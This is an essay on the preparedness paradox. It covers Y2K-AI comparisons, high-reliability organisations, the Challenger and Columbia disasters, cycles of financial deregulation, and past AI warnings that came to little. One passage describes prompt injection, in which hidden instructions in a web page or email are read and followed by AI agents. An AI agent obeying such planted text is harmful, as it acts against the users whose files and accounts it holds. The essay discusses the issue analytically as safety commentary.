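In 2023 the columnist Peggy Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, passed on an acquaintance's theory that the 21st century has been "a reverse Y2K". According to the theory, people did not resist when computers began to divide society and addict children, because 2000 had turned out all right. This resembles the preparedness paradox, with complacency spreading from one technology to the next, but she gives no evidence that the bug affected people's attitude to social media. She wants society to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". She is using the response to the bug as a model while implying that the bug was not a real danger, although she allows that the remedies "may have saved the day".

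Loeb thinks the danger was real and people dealt with it successfully. He says we cannot tell from the episode whether AI will end the world, and uses it to draw attention to more ordinary risks. American data standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years to save money. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about them in 1971, but by the time most people took notice, banks and power companies depended on the affected systems. Loeb fears that organisations are now building AI into the same services with as little thought about what might go wrong decades later. His comparison is stronger than most because it would still work if the bug had threatened nothing worse than expensive disruption.

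*The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, a column by Kenneth Smith (2026), appeared in November 2026 with the subheading "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". Readers will interpret such a headline according to what they already believe about the bug. Someone who thinks it was a hoax will take the headline to mean that AI is harmless, while someone who repaired computers in 1999 may take it to mean that there is a lot of work to do.

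The comparison with AI is limited in several ways, whichever side uses it:

- The bug had a fixed date, so everyone could check the forecasts on the same morning. With AI there will be no particular day on which people can agree that the danger has passed.
- Programmers knew how to repair it. Nobody has a comparable repair that would make every future AI system safe.
- Nobody wanted to keep the fault. A company lost nothing useful when it corrected its dates, whereas the skill that lets an AI model find security flaws is valuable to defenders as well as attackers.
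- Anyone could test a computer by changing its clock. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Y2K* thought that this must have been the decisive advantage, because people could see cheaply and quickly what would happen if they did nothing. Developers can test an AI model without its safeguards, but they cannot set a clock forward to see how a much more capable model will behave.

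## Does a good safety record weaken the effort behind it?

Programmers could stop working on the millennium bug once they had corrected the dates. Staff at an airport or a nuclear power station have to prevent accidents every day, and after years without one they may put less effort into it. Unlike voters who never hear about a levee, they know the protection exists because they operate it. If even they come to underrate the danger, publicizing the protection won't be enough to keep other people from underrating it.

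The organisational theorist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because workers constantly adjust what they do, and a non-event because, as a result, nothing unusual happens. *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (Weick, 1987) draws its examples from air traffic control and NASA. Suppose a controller sees that two airliners will soon be too close together and tells one to climb. They pass at a safe distance, and the passengers never learn that anything needed correcting. The controller may do this many times in a shift and have nothing to report at the end.

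In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his book on human error, the psychologist James Reason describes an operation on a baby's heart in which the surgeon forgot to remove a swab. A nurse's count showed one was missing, but the surgeon ignored her warnings. After ten minutes she refused to hand over any more instruments, so the surgeon had to look for the swab and found it in time. Someone who knew only that the operation had gone well would have no reason to think the nurse's count had mattered.

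*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) explains Weick's point that when people see nothing, they presume that nothing is happening and that nothing will happen if they keep acting as before. That is reasonable as long as they do keep acting as before. Problems start when conditions change, or when a manager cuts a job whose results never appeared in any report.

### How success wears protection away

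In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason argued that organisations trade protection against production. Managers can measure output every day, but they notice protection mainly when it fails. After an accident they spend more on safety, and as the memory fades, they use the extra margin to produce more. One of his examples is the miner's safety lamp of 1815, which was less likely than a naked flame to ignite gas. Mine owners used it to open seams that had been too dangerous to work, and explosions became more common. The owners could use the lamp to produce more coal without ceasing to believe in the danger.

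Inattention can have the same effect. Reason borrows the phrase "the unrocked boat" from Constance Perin, who used it for the gradual loss of safeguards in the mostly uneventful years before the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He also applies it to Barings Bank, whose London managers noticed shortly before the bank collapsed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that something else had always seemed more pressing.

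In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an operation can drift towards the limit of what is safe without any single bad decision. The drift happens because managers look for cheaper ways to work and employees look for easier ones. People know when they are running out of money or energy, but they may not discover the safety limit until they cross it.

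Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could hide this drift. Suppose a factory has 100 dangerous faults a year and three independent checks, each of which misses one fault in 100. On average, a fault will get past all three once in 10,000 years. If the factory drops one check to save money, the average wait falls to 100 years. The risk has risen a hundredfold, but there is still a 90 per cent chance that the next decade will pass without an accident, so the manager who dropped the check will probably keep an excellent safety record. If a successor drops a second check for the same reason, the factory can expect about one accident a year.

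### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

This was the 25th shuttle flight. Engineers had found heat damage to O-rings after seven of the previous 24, although the design did not allow for any. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had accepted growing damage because earlier damage had not caused an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. He also objected to officials' claim that a ring burned through a third of its radius had a safety factor of three, since the rings were not supposed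 to burn at all and any burning was already a failure.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any earlier flight. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, some of them in warm weather, so temperature did not seem decisive. The commission also considered the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, this pattern would occur about once in 300 times. The engineers could therefore have found the evidence they needed by comparing the uneventful flights with the others.

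According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the second O-ring also made people overconfident. They expected it to hold if the first failed, but the first ring's failure caused the second to fail.

The space shuttle returned safely from its first 24 flights. By the formula for zero events, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per flight, so it could not show that the shuttle was safe. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to one in 100. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights ended in disaster.

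In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people involved in the accident had mostly followed NASA's rules. They reviewed the damage, judged it acceptable, and used that judgement as the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If she was right, telling managers to obey the rules would not have been enough, because the review process had made the damage seem normal.

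NASA redesigned the joint, and the next 87 flights returned safely. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images, even though the original design prohibited it. Foam had broken away from the same part of the tank at least six times before. After one of these pieces hit a booster in October 2002, managers ordered a study of the cause but let the next two flights go ahead before the study was due. The board concluded that each safe landing had made foam look more like a maintenance problem than a threat to the crew.

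These flights were near misses, and NASA, much like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, took them as signs that the danger was tolerable. Hindsight makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was. By 2003 NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could be fatal, and most of those parts never caused an accident. NASA could not have grounded the fleet over every irregularity, but it had no adequate explanation of why the rings burned or the foam came off, and it treated the safe landings as a substitute for one.

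### How organisations try to stay alert

Some organisations have operated dangerous systems for decades with few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations (HROs), and the usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) identifies five habits of HROs. These organisations are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people who know most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

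Of the habits of high-reliability organizations (HROs), preoccupation with failure is the most relevant to long periods without accidents. *High-Reliability Health Care* describes HROs as never satisfied with having gone many months or years without an accident. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out all the ways the plant could fail.

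Reminders like these have to be based on information. Reason recommends collecting reports of incidents and near misses, as airlines do, and regularly checking the system's "vital signs". His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear industry. He quotes the nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people did not tell one another about accidents at power stations, so nobody could learn from them. The industry had a good record before Chernobyl partly because people kept quiet about accidents.

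The psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposes in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that organisations study their successes as well, because one that investigates only its accidents ignores nearly everything it does. If an operation goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the other 9,999 cases could show how people keep it safe. Studying them is a good way to find the adjustments Weick described before somebody cuts them. But it would not have helped NASA if the agency had counted every safe landing as a success without looking at the rings.

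The research on HROs has a serious weakness. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common, but other organisations may have had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. The research could also be circular if an organisation counts as highly reliable only until something goes wrong.

Leveson and colleagues argue that examples can't settle the dispute between HRO theory and its main rival, Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. A history of near misses with nuclear weapons, for example, could be evidence of good luck or of good defences. Leveson and colleagues also think that the HRO researchers gave too much credit to attitudes and too little to engineering. Air traffic control is safe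 partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and left enough room between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. The HRO researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had many ways to delay or divert a landing.

HRO researchers can reply that they set out to describe how some organisations manage dangerous work, and that the habits can be tested elsewhere. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed nurses in 125 units of 13 American hospitals. Units where the nurses reported more of these habits had fewer recorded medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. This comparison includes bad performers as well as good ones, which answers part of the criticism. But it can't show that the habits caused the difference, and catastrophes, unlike falls, are too rare to count in this way.

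### What AI developers could learn

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends the habits of high-reliability organizations (HROs) to AI developers but says they are "not a panacea". Engineers understand nuclear reactors through well-established theory and can test the parts until they fail. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI models work, and models can acquire new abilities without warning. So an AI developer has less reason than a reactor operator to assume that the next year will resemble the last.

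The paper illustrates the danger with an invented company whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for more capable models. The company releases a model anyway, and an inexperienced hacker uses it to get further into a bank's network than any hacker had before, but fails in the end. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive replies that last time "it turned out to be fine". Terrorists later use a stronger model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The executive makes the same inference as NASA's managers did about foam, though the story is not evidence that companies behave this way.

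Some of the advice in the *Overview* could encourage that inference. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could wait to train or release stronger systems until the current ones have proved safe over time. Waiting gives people a chance to find faults, but a good record with one model is much weaker evidence about a more powerful one. They also describe an ideal future with few notable small failures, and take this as a sign of a strong safety culture. It could equally mean that nobody is reporting the failures, as in the Soviet nuclear industry.

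More recent writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using a person's files and accounts. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read and follow. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies know about this weakness but still give agents more access with less human checking, because no disaster has followed. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison predicted that coding agents were due for a security disaster comparable to Challenger. The analogy is plausible, but showing that developers are repeating NASA's mistake would require measuring whether they relax their checks after periods without an attack.

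### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

The miner's lamp suggests a more radical worry, that safety measures could increase harm by letting people take on greater dangers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make this argument about AI in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so with it she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

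Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise is wrong. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not grow more dangerous over time. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

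One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that perfection is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if powerful AI helped with safety, they argue, its ability to cause harm would sometimes outpace that help. These are good reasons to expect very high reliability to be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure were 10 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of never having a failure would be about 81 per cent. People could also stop building more powerful systems.

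Another reply accepts that a failure will happen but aims to limit the damage, as handles on the cliff would help the climber slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues concede that this could be a good idea, but they doubt that people could contain a failure of very powerful AI. They also worry that such measures might delay the failure until AI is stronger.

The argument also looks only at the first failure. Suppose that AI becomes one unit more powerful each year, and that the damage from a failure equals AI's power at the time. The yearly chance of failure is 50 per cent without safeguards and 10 per cent with them. With these invented figures, the expected damage depends on what people do next:

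| Development of more powerful AI | Expected damage without safeguards | Expected damage with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Continues until the first failure, then stops for good | 2 | 10 |
| Stops after five years, or at the first failure if that comes sooner | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Continues for ten years, whatever happens | 27.5 | 5.5 |

Safeguards make things worse in the first case, the one Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. In the second, they may prevent any failure before development ends. In the third, withholding them adds early disasters without preventing later ones.

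Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case like the third. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is much larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster could lead people to take precautions against a later one. That is possible, but elsewhere they argue that people and institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons of one AI failure to the next system. If so, deliberately allowing an early disaster would kill thousands for little benefit. The shuttle programme is a discouraging precedent, because after Challenger NASA repaired the joint but kept flying with foam loss that it could not explain.

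The argument is more convincing when developers use the benefits of a safeguard to make AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues identify a similar problem in training models to satisfy users. The training makes models less likely to produce toxic language, but it also makes them more capable, because users prefer cleverer assistants. They propose measuring both effects and favouring research that improves safety more than capability. Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model would qualify, since they don't make it better at writing code.

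## Do long calm periods lead governments to loosen financial rules?

People in finance have long responded to apparent safety by taking more risk. Governments write stricter rules for banks after a crisis, and they have often relaxed them before the next one. A long calm period could encourage banks and borrowers to take more risk under the same rules, or it could encourage politicians to loosen the rules. There is much better evidence for the first effect.

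### How calm makes borrowers fragile

The economist Hyman Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, argued that a long run of good years makes an economy less stable. He distinguished borrowers by how they can pay their debts:

- A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan out of income.
- A speculative borrower can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due.
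- A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest, and has to borrow more or sell something to keep going.

Suppose a landlord collects $100,000 a year in rent and has borrowed $1.6 million at 5 per cent. The interest is $80,000, and the remaining $20,000 a year is too little to repay the loan when it falls due, so this is speculative finance. If the lender will renew the loan only at 7 per cent, the interest rises to $112,000, which is more than the rent, and the landlord becomes a Ponzi borrower. A more cautious landlord with the same rent and a $400,000 loan would owe $28,000 in interest at the higher rate and could keep repaying the loan.

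The mechanism works as follows.

1. In good years, borrowers' incomes hold up and most of them pay on time.
2. Borrowers and lenders come to expect this, and accept a smaller margin of safety.
3. Speculative and Ponzi borrowers take on a larger share of the debt.
4. A rise in interest rates or a fall in income, which hedge borrowers would have survived, leaves many people unable to pay.
5. They sell what they own, prices fall, and other borrowers get into trouble.

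Minsky thought a crisis could start without a shock from outside the economy. A central bank that raised interest rates to fight inflation could turn speculative borrowers into Ponzi ones. A crisis can develop if each lender slightly underestimates the risk of the next loan, even if everyone still believes that crises can happen.

### Two centuries of stock prices

In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this idea using data on 259 banking crises and stock prices from 60 countries, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States. For each country and year, they measured volatility, which is how widely monthly returns varied over 12 months. Normal volatility differs between countries and changes over the decades, so they used past data to estimate a slowly moving trend for each country. They counted volatility as low when it was below that trend.

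In a model that allowed for factors such as inflation and government debt, the level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long periods of low volatility did. If volatility had been 1 per cent below its trend over the previous five years, the probability of a crisis was 1.01 per cent higher. This seems to mean percentage points, since the paper describes the effect as economically meaningful. If so, the increase is large. A typical rich country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years, or a probability of 2.7 per cent a year, which an extra 1.01 points would raise to about 3.7 per cent.

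The effect was weaker when they averaged volatility over one year (0.64) or ten years (0.84). They suggest that calm has to last a few years before people change their expectations, but that after a long time it seems normal and people stop increasing their risk.

Danielsson and colleagues also looked at the steps in between, and found that lending grew too fast after long periods of low volatility across 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards. Across 31 countries with data from the 1980s, banks and other financial firms also increased their leverage, meaning they owned more assets for each dollar of their own capital. A bank with $100 of assets and $90 of debts can survive a 6 per cent fall in the value of its assets, but one with $95 of debts cannot.

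This is good evidence for Minsky's mechanism, though it does not prove that calm causes crises. Low interest rates, for instance, might both steady the stock market and encourage borrowing. The study also includes calm that regulators did not produce. It shows that quiet markets tend to come before trouble, but it does not examine whether governments weakened their rules in the meantime.

### When politicians loosen the rules

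In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee describes a political pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, ambitious politicians respond to voters' anger by taking on the financial industry and passing strict laws. As the anger fades, regulators apply the new laws half-heartedly, and legislators eventually weaken them.

Coffee's explanation is that banks are few, rich and well organised, while the people the rules protect are numerous and scattered. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because reducing risk to the whole financial system can mean less lending and fewer jobs. He calls preventing such risk "a political orphan". On this account, governments can loosen the rules once the public stops paying attention, even if people never decide that the danger was illusory. Similarly, in the thermostat model,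 support for new measures can fall while people remain just as worried.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, notes that Europe acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 but had not undone its reforms. He thinks the reforms survived because no single party or election can change policy across the whole European Union. If he is right, calm alone does not lead governments to deregulate. But Europe also had less calm, since the crisis in Spain and Ireland continued for several years after the American one ended, which may also explain why its reforms survived.

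Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018) examines ten financial booms and crashes, from Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of 2008. In almost every case, the government loosened its rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Sweden's crisis in the 1990s fit the pattern least, because although the government had freed banks from old restrictions, supervision did not weaken and corruption remained low.

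Dagher offers two hypotheses about why this happens. One is that voters and politicians share the market's optimism. If they think a crash is unlikely, even an honest politician will see little reason to keep expensive rules. The other is that voters learn about financial regulation only after a crisis and then lose interest, so the industry gradually gains influence over the regulators. The first hypothesis is close to the preparedness paradox, and the second is closer to Coffee's account.

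He tests neither, but American surveys give the first some support. Public confidence in banks peaked around 1999, when Congress repealed a major banking law, and again at the height of the housing boom. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) adds a mathematical model in which elections make the cycle worse. In the model, capable politicians take risks to show off their ability, so they loosen the rules too much, even given what people knew at the time.

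Dagher chose famous crashes and looked at what had come before them. This method leaves out deregulation that did no harm and calm periods in which governments left the rules alone. Booms also differ from periods that are merely calm. Banks have more to gain from looser rules while prices are rising, so they may lobby harder whatever anyone thinks about the danger.

### The repeal of Glass-Steagall

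In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which kept commercial banks, which take deposits, from underwriting stocks and bonds. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, relaxed many of the act's restrictions in the 1980s. In November 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed the ban on banks and securities firms belonging to the same group. The Senate approved the bill by 90 to 8 (Voteview, *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 354*, 1999), and the House of Representatives approved it by 362 to 57.

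In *Remarks on Signing the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, President Clinton (1999) said the old law had "worked pretty well for the industrial economy" but no longer suited a very different world. In a written statement, he added that removing barriers to competition would make the financial system more stable, because firms could earn money from more kinds of business.

In the Senate Banking Committee's *Gramm's Statement at Signing Ceremony for Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (1999), Senator Phil Gramm said that people in the 1930s had believed government was the answer, and that "we have learned that government is not the answer". When Congress passed the bill, he contrasted the Depression with "this era of economic prosperity". These remarks come close to treating good times as evidence that the rules were unnecessary. But Gramm also had ideological reasons. In a speech at a Texas law school that September,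 he said that almost the only people who disputed the bill's basic idea were those who thought tearing down the Berlin Wall had been a mistake.

Senator Bob Kerrey dismissed the danger most clearly, saying that fears of "a meltdown like 1929" were "dramatically overblown" (quoted in GOOD's *Prophetic 1999 Times Article on Financial Deregulation*). The quotation does not show whether he thought so because there had been no such meltdown for 70 years or because he trusted the other protections.

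One of New York's senators remembered a more recent disaster, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many mortgage lenders failed and taxpayers paid for the rescue. He told the Senate that avoiding a repeat had dominated his thinking about the bill's safety (Congressional Record, 1999). He believed a repeat was almost impossible because of the bill's capital requirements and its "firewalls", which were meant to keep insured deposits away from risky business. He was overconfident, but he did not deny that the danger had existed.

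The bill's opponents accused its supporters of forgetting why the old rules existed. In the Congressional Record's *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999* (1999), Senator Paul Wellstone called Glass-Steagall one of several "stabilizers" that Congress had adopted to prevent another Depression. He quoted the columnist William Safire, who wrote that few people remembered the reason for the old firewalls. Wellstone also offered a rival explanation for the vote, noting that finance, insurance and real estate interests had spent more than $200 million on lobbying in the previous year.

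People still disagree about whether the repeal contributed to the crisis of 2008. American Banker's *10 Years On GLB Reform Was Wasted Opportunity* (2009) reports that few said it had directly caused the crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, were investment banks, not the combinations of deposit-taking banks and securities firms that the repeal allowed. Glass-Steagall had not stopped banks from making bad mortgage loans either. But some of those behind the repeal conceded that they should have toughened supervision of the huge firms it encouraged, which became too big for a government to let fail. The repeal was probably not a main cause of the crisis, but the failure to supervise those firms made the crisis harder to manage.

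### From the Dodd-Frank Act to Silicon Valley Bank

Congress responded to the 2008 crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act limited banks' trading for their own profit, created a consumer protection bureau, and introduced stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

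The timing fits the regulatory cycle. ProMarket notes that in early 2017 the new administration promised to roll back Dodd-Frank while the stock market was breaking records. But supporters of looser rules mostly gave other reasons. President Trump had promised policies to encourage growth and create jobs, and banks complained about the cost of complying. Coffee, who thinks the retreat went too far, agrees that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, and suspects that $250 billion was too high.

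Some critics of the act argued that it did too little to prevent a crisis. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* argued that the act had high costs and had not credibly reduced the chance of another major crisis. This criticism is almost the reverse of the preparedness paradox, because it assumes that the danger is still there.

It is also uncertain how much of the calm the new rules had produced. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) points out that one measure of risk to the global financial system was higher than in 2008. It also cites research by Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the reforms had not materially changed important measures of banks' risk-taking.

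Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve published its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, and then the supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. It also concluded that the weaker rules and less assertive approach that followed the 2018 law had hindered supervision. It said stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, but did not claim that the old rules would have saved it.

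In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks, as the regulatory cycle would predict. The banks campaigned against the proposal, and it never took effect. In November 2025 regulators instead loosened an extra limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital, and the change took effect in April 2026. They said the old limit discouraged banks from low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. That may be correct. A long calm cannot explain the decision, because a major bank had failed less than three years earlier.

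### Did calm cause the loosening?

If growing confidence during quiet years were the main cause of deregulation, strict rules might be expected to last for roughly similar periods. They have not:

| Rule | Year introduced | Year repealed or loosened | Years between | Pressures for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble Act, which restricted new companies in Britain | 1720 | 1825 | 105 | Lobbying during a boom |
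| Glass-Steagall's ban on combining banks and securities firms | 1933 | 1999 | 66 | Competition, new technology, belief in free markets, lobbying |
| Dodd-Frank's threshold of $50 billion | 2010 | 2018 | 8 | Compliance costs, hopes for growth, lobbying |

The 66 years before the repeal of Glass-Steagall also included a crisis. Congress loosened the rules for savings and loan associations in 1982, and by 1989 taxpayers were paying for a rescue, as Wellstone reminded the Senate during the 1999 debate. Congress passed the repeal anyway, which suggests that memory of a crisis is not enough to protect strict rules.

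Loosening a rule sometimes corrects a mistake. After accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which led regulators to require expensive checks on companies' internal controls. Regulators relaxed the requirement for smaller companies in 2006, and Congress exempted some newer companies in 2012. Coffee regards the original burden on small companies as excessive, so these changes do not show complacency. Governments also do not always abandon a rule after it succeeds. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer has stayed in force since the 1980s.

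Calm could still contribute to looser rules even if nobody cites it in a speech. Banks want looser rules in most years, but they seem to win more often when voters are not angry. In a quiet year, a bank can say exactly what it spent on compliance, while nobody can point to the crisis that the spending prevented. In this account, lobbying and compliance costs are the direct causes of the loosening, and calm makes the banks' arguments more persuasive. This is the most plausible version of the claim, though the historical studies do not measure how much of the loosening calm explains.

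Speaking in 1999, Clinton said Glass-Steagall had worked, but he wanted to repeal it because he thought circumstances had changed. So even people who accept that a protection succeeded can conclude that it is no longer necessary.

The US Supreme Court divided over a similar inference in Shelby County v. Holder (2013). It struck down the formula that determined which states and counties needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. The majority acknowledged that minority registration and turnout had improved largely because of the Voting Rights Act, but objected that the formula relied on figures from the 1960s and early 1970s. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that ending a requirement that still worked was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

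Ginsburg had evidence that attempts to discriminate had continued. Between 1982 and 2006, the Justice Department had used the requirement to block more than 700 voting changes that it judged discriminatory. Bank regulators can list the weaknesses they made banks correct, but they would find it much harder to show which ones would have caused a crisis.

### Regulating without a remembered crisis

In both American sequences, strict rules followed a crisis. Voters who had lost their savings or homes knew that banks could fail, and for a time their anger outweighed the industry's lobbying. Governments that want strict AI rules before any such crisis would have to pass them without the public anger that Coffee thinks is needed to overcome well-organised opponents.

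AI rules would also be easier to attack during a quiet period than financial rules. Wellstone could remind the Senate of the Depression and the savings and loan crisis, and he still lost by a wide margin. A legislator defending an AI rule would have to rely on test results, near misses and forecasts. Past crises also give bank regulators some idea of how large a loss a bank should be able to survive, but they have still struggled to decide whether strict supervision should begin at $50 billion or $250 billion in assets. AI regulators would have to set their thresholds with much less evidence, so some of their rules would probably be too strict, and loosening them later would not always be a sign of complacency.

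## What was concluded when feared harms from AI did not appear?

Little visible harm has followed several warnings about AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator, in 2024 technology companies prepared for a flood of election deepfakes, and in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Each time, some people concluded that the danger had been hype. Their evidence was good in the first two cases but much weaker in the third.

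### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company said it would not release the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. The phrase most people remember, "too dangerous to release", came from headlines.

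OpenAI then published the model in stages, starting with a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. During those nine months, its staff and outside researchers studied whether readers found the model's text credible and whether software could detect it. They also watched online forums for misuse. In its report on the release, OpenAI described some talk of misuse but no direct misuse, and judged that the people talking had little technical skill. In November the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

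Before the full release of GPT-2, the delay could have explained why no wave of propaganda appeared. But nobody has documented such a wave since the release either. A delay can prevent harm only while it lasts or by giving people time to prepare, and it is hard to believe that a few detection programs kept propagandists away. The protection was also incomplete during the delay, because two graduate students published their own model of the same size in August.

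The warning was therefore a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though a tentative one with fairly minor consequences. Critics had already complained in February, including Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. People have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. It is easy to compare with Mythos because Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

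In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models to write posts and comments, so it would be a mistake to conclude that machine-written propaganda was never going to happen. OpenAI did not think the campaigns had gained much of an audience by using the models.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and noted that nearly three billion people would be voting. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

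In February, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections, and to respond when it appeared on their services. The same month, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, and several companies made their image generators refuse to depict candidates.

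Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London then counted the fakes that had spread widely. They found 16 in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the American election in November, they reported no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result. But they said they lacked good data on how such material affects voters, so their finding does not show that the disinformation had no effect.

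Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the main elections. It partly credited its existing policies, which it said had been enough to reduce the risk. Its image generator had also refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Those refusals may have averted fewer harms than their number suggests, because many of the users may have wanted a joke, and anyone set on deceiving voters could have tried another generator.

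Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a different explanation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intention to deceive in half of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that misinformation depends mainly on people's demand for it, so a cheaper supply makes little difference.

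Their explanation fits the evidence better than prevention does. Anyone could download image and voice generators that no company filtered. If convincing fakes were enough to swing elections, people using those tools should have done more damage. The forecast that a wave of deepfakes would decide elections in 2024 was therefore mostly a false alarm. Some of the measures may still have prevented smaller harms, such as more calls like the one in New Hampshire.

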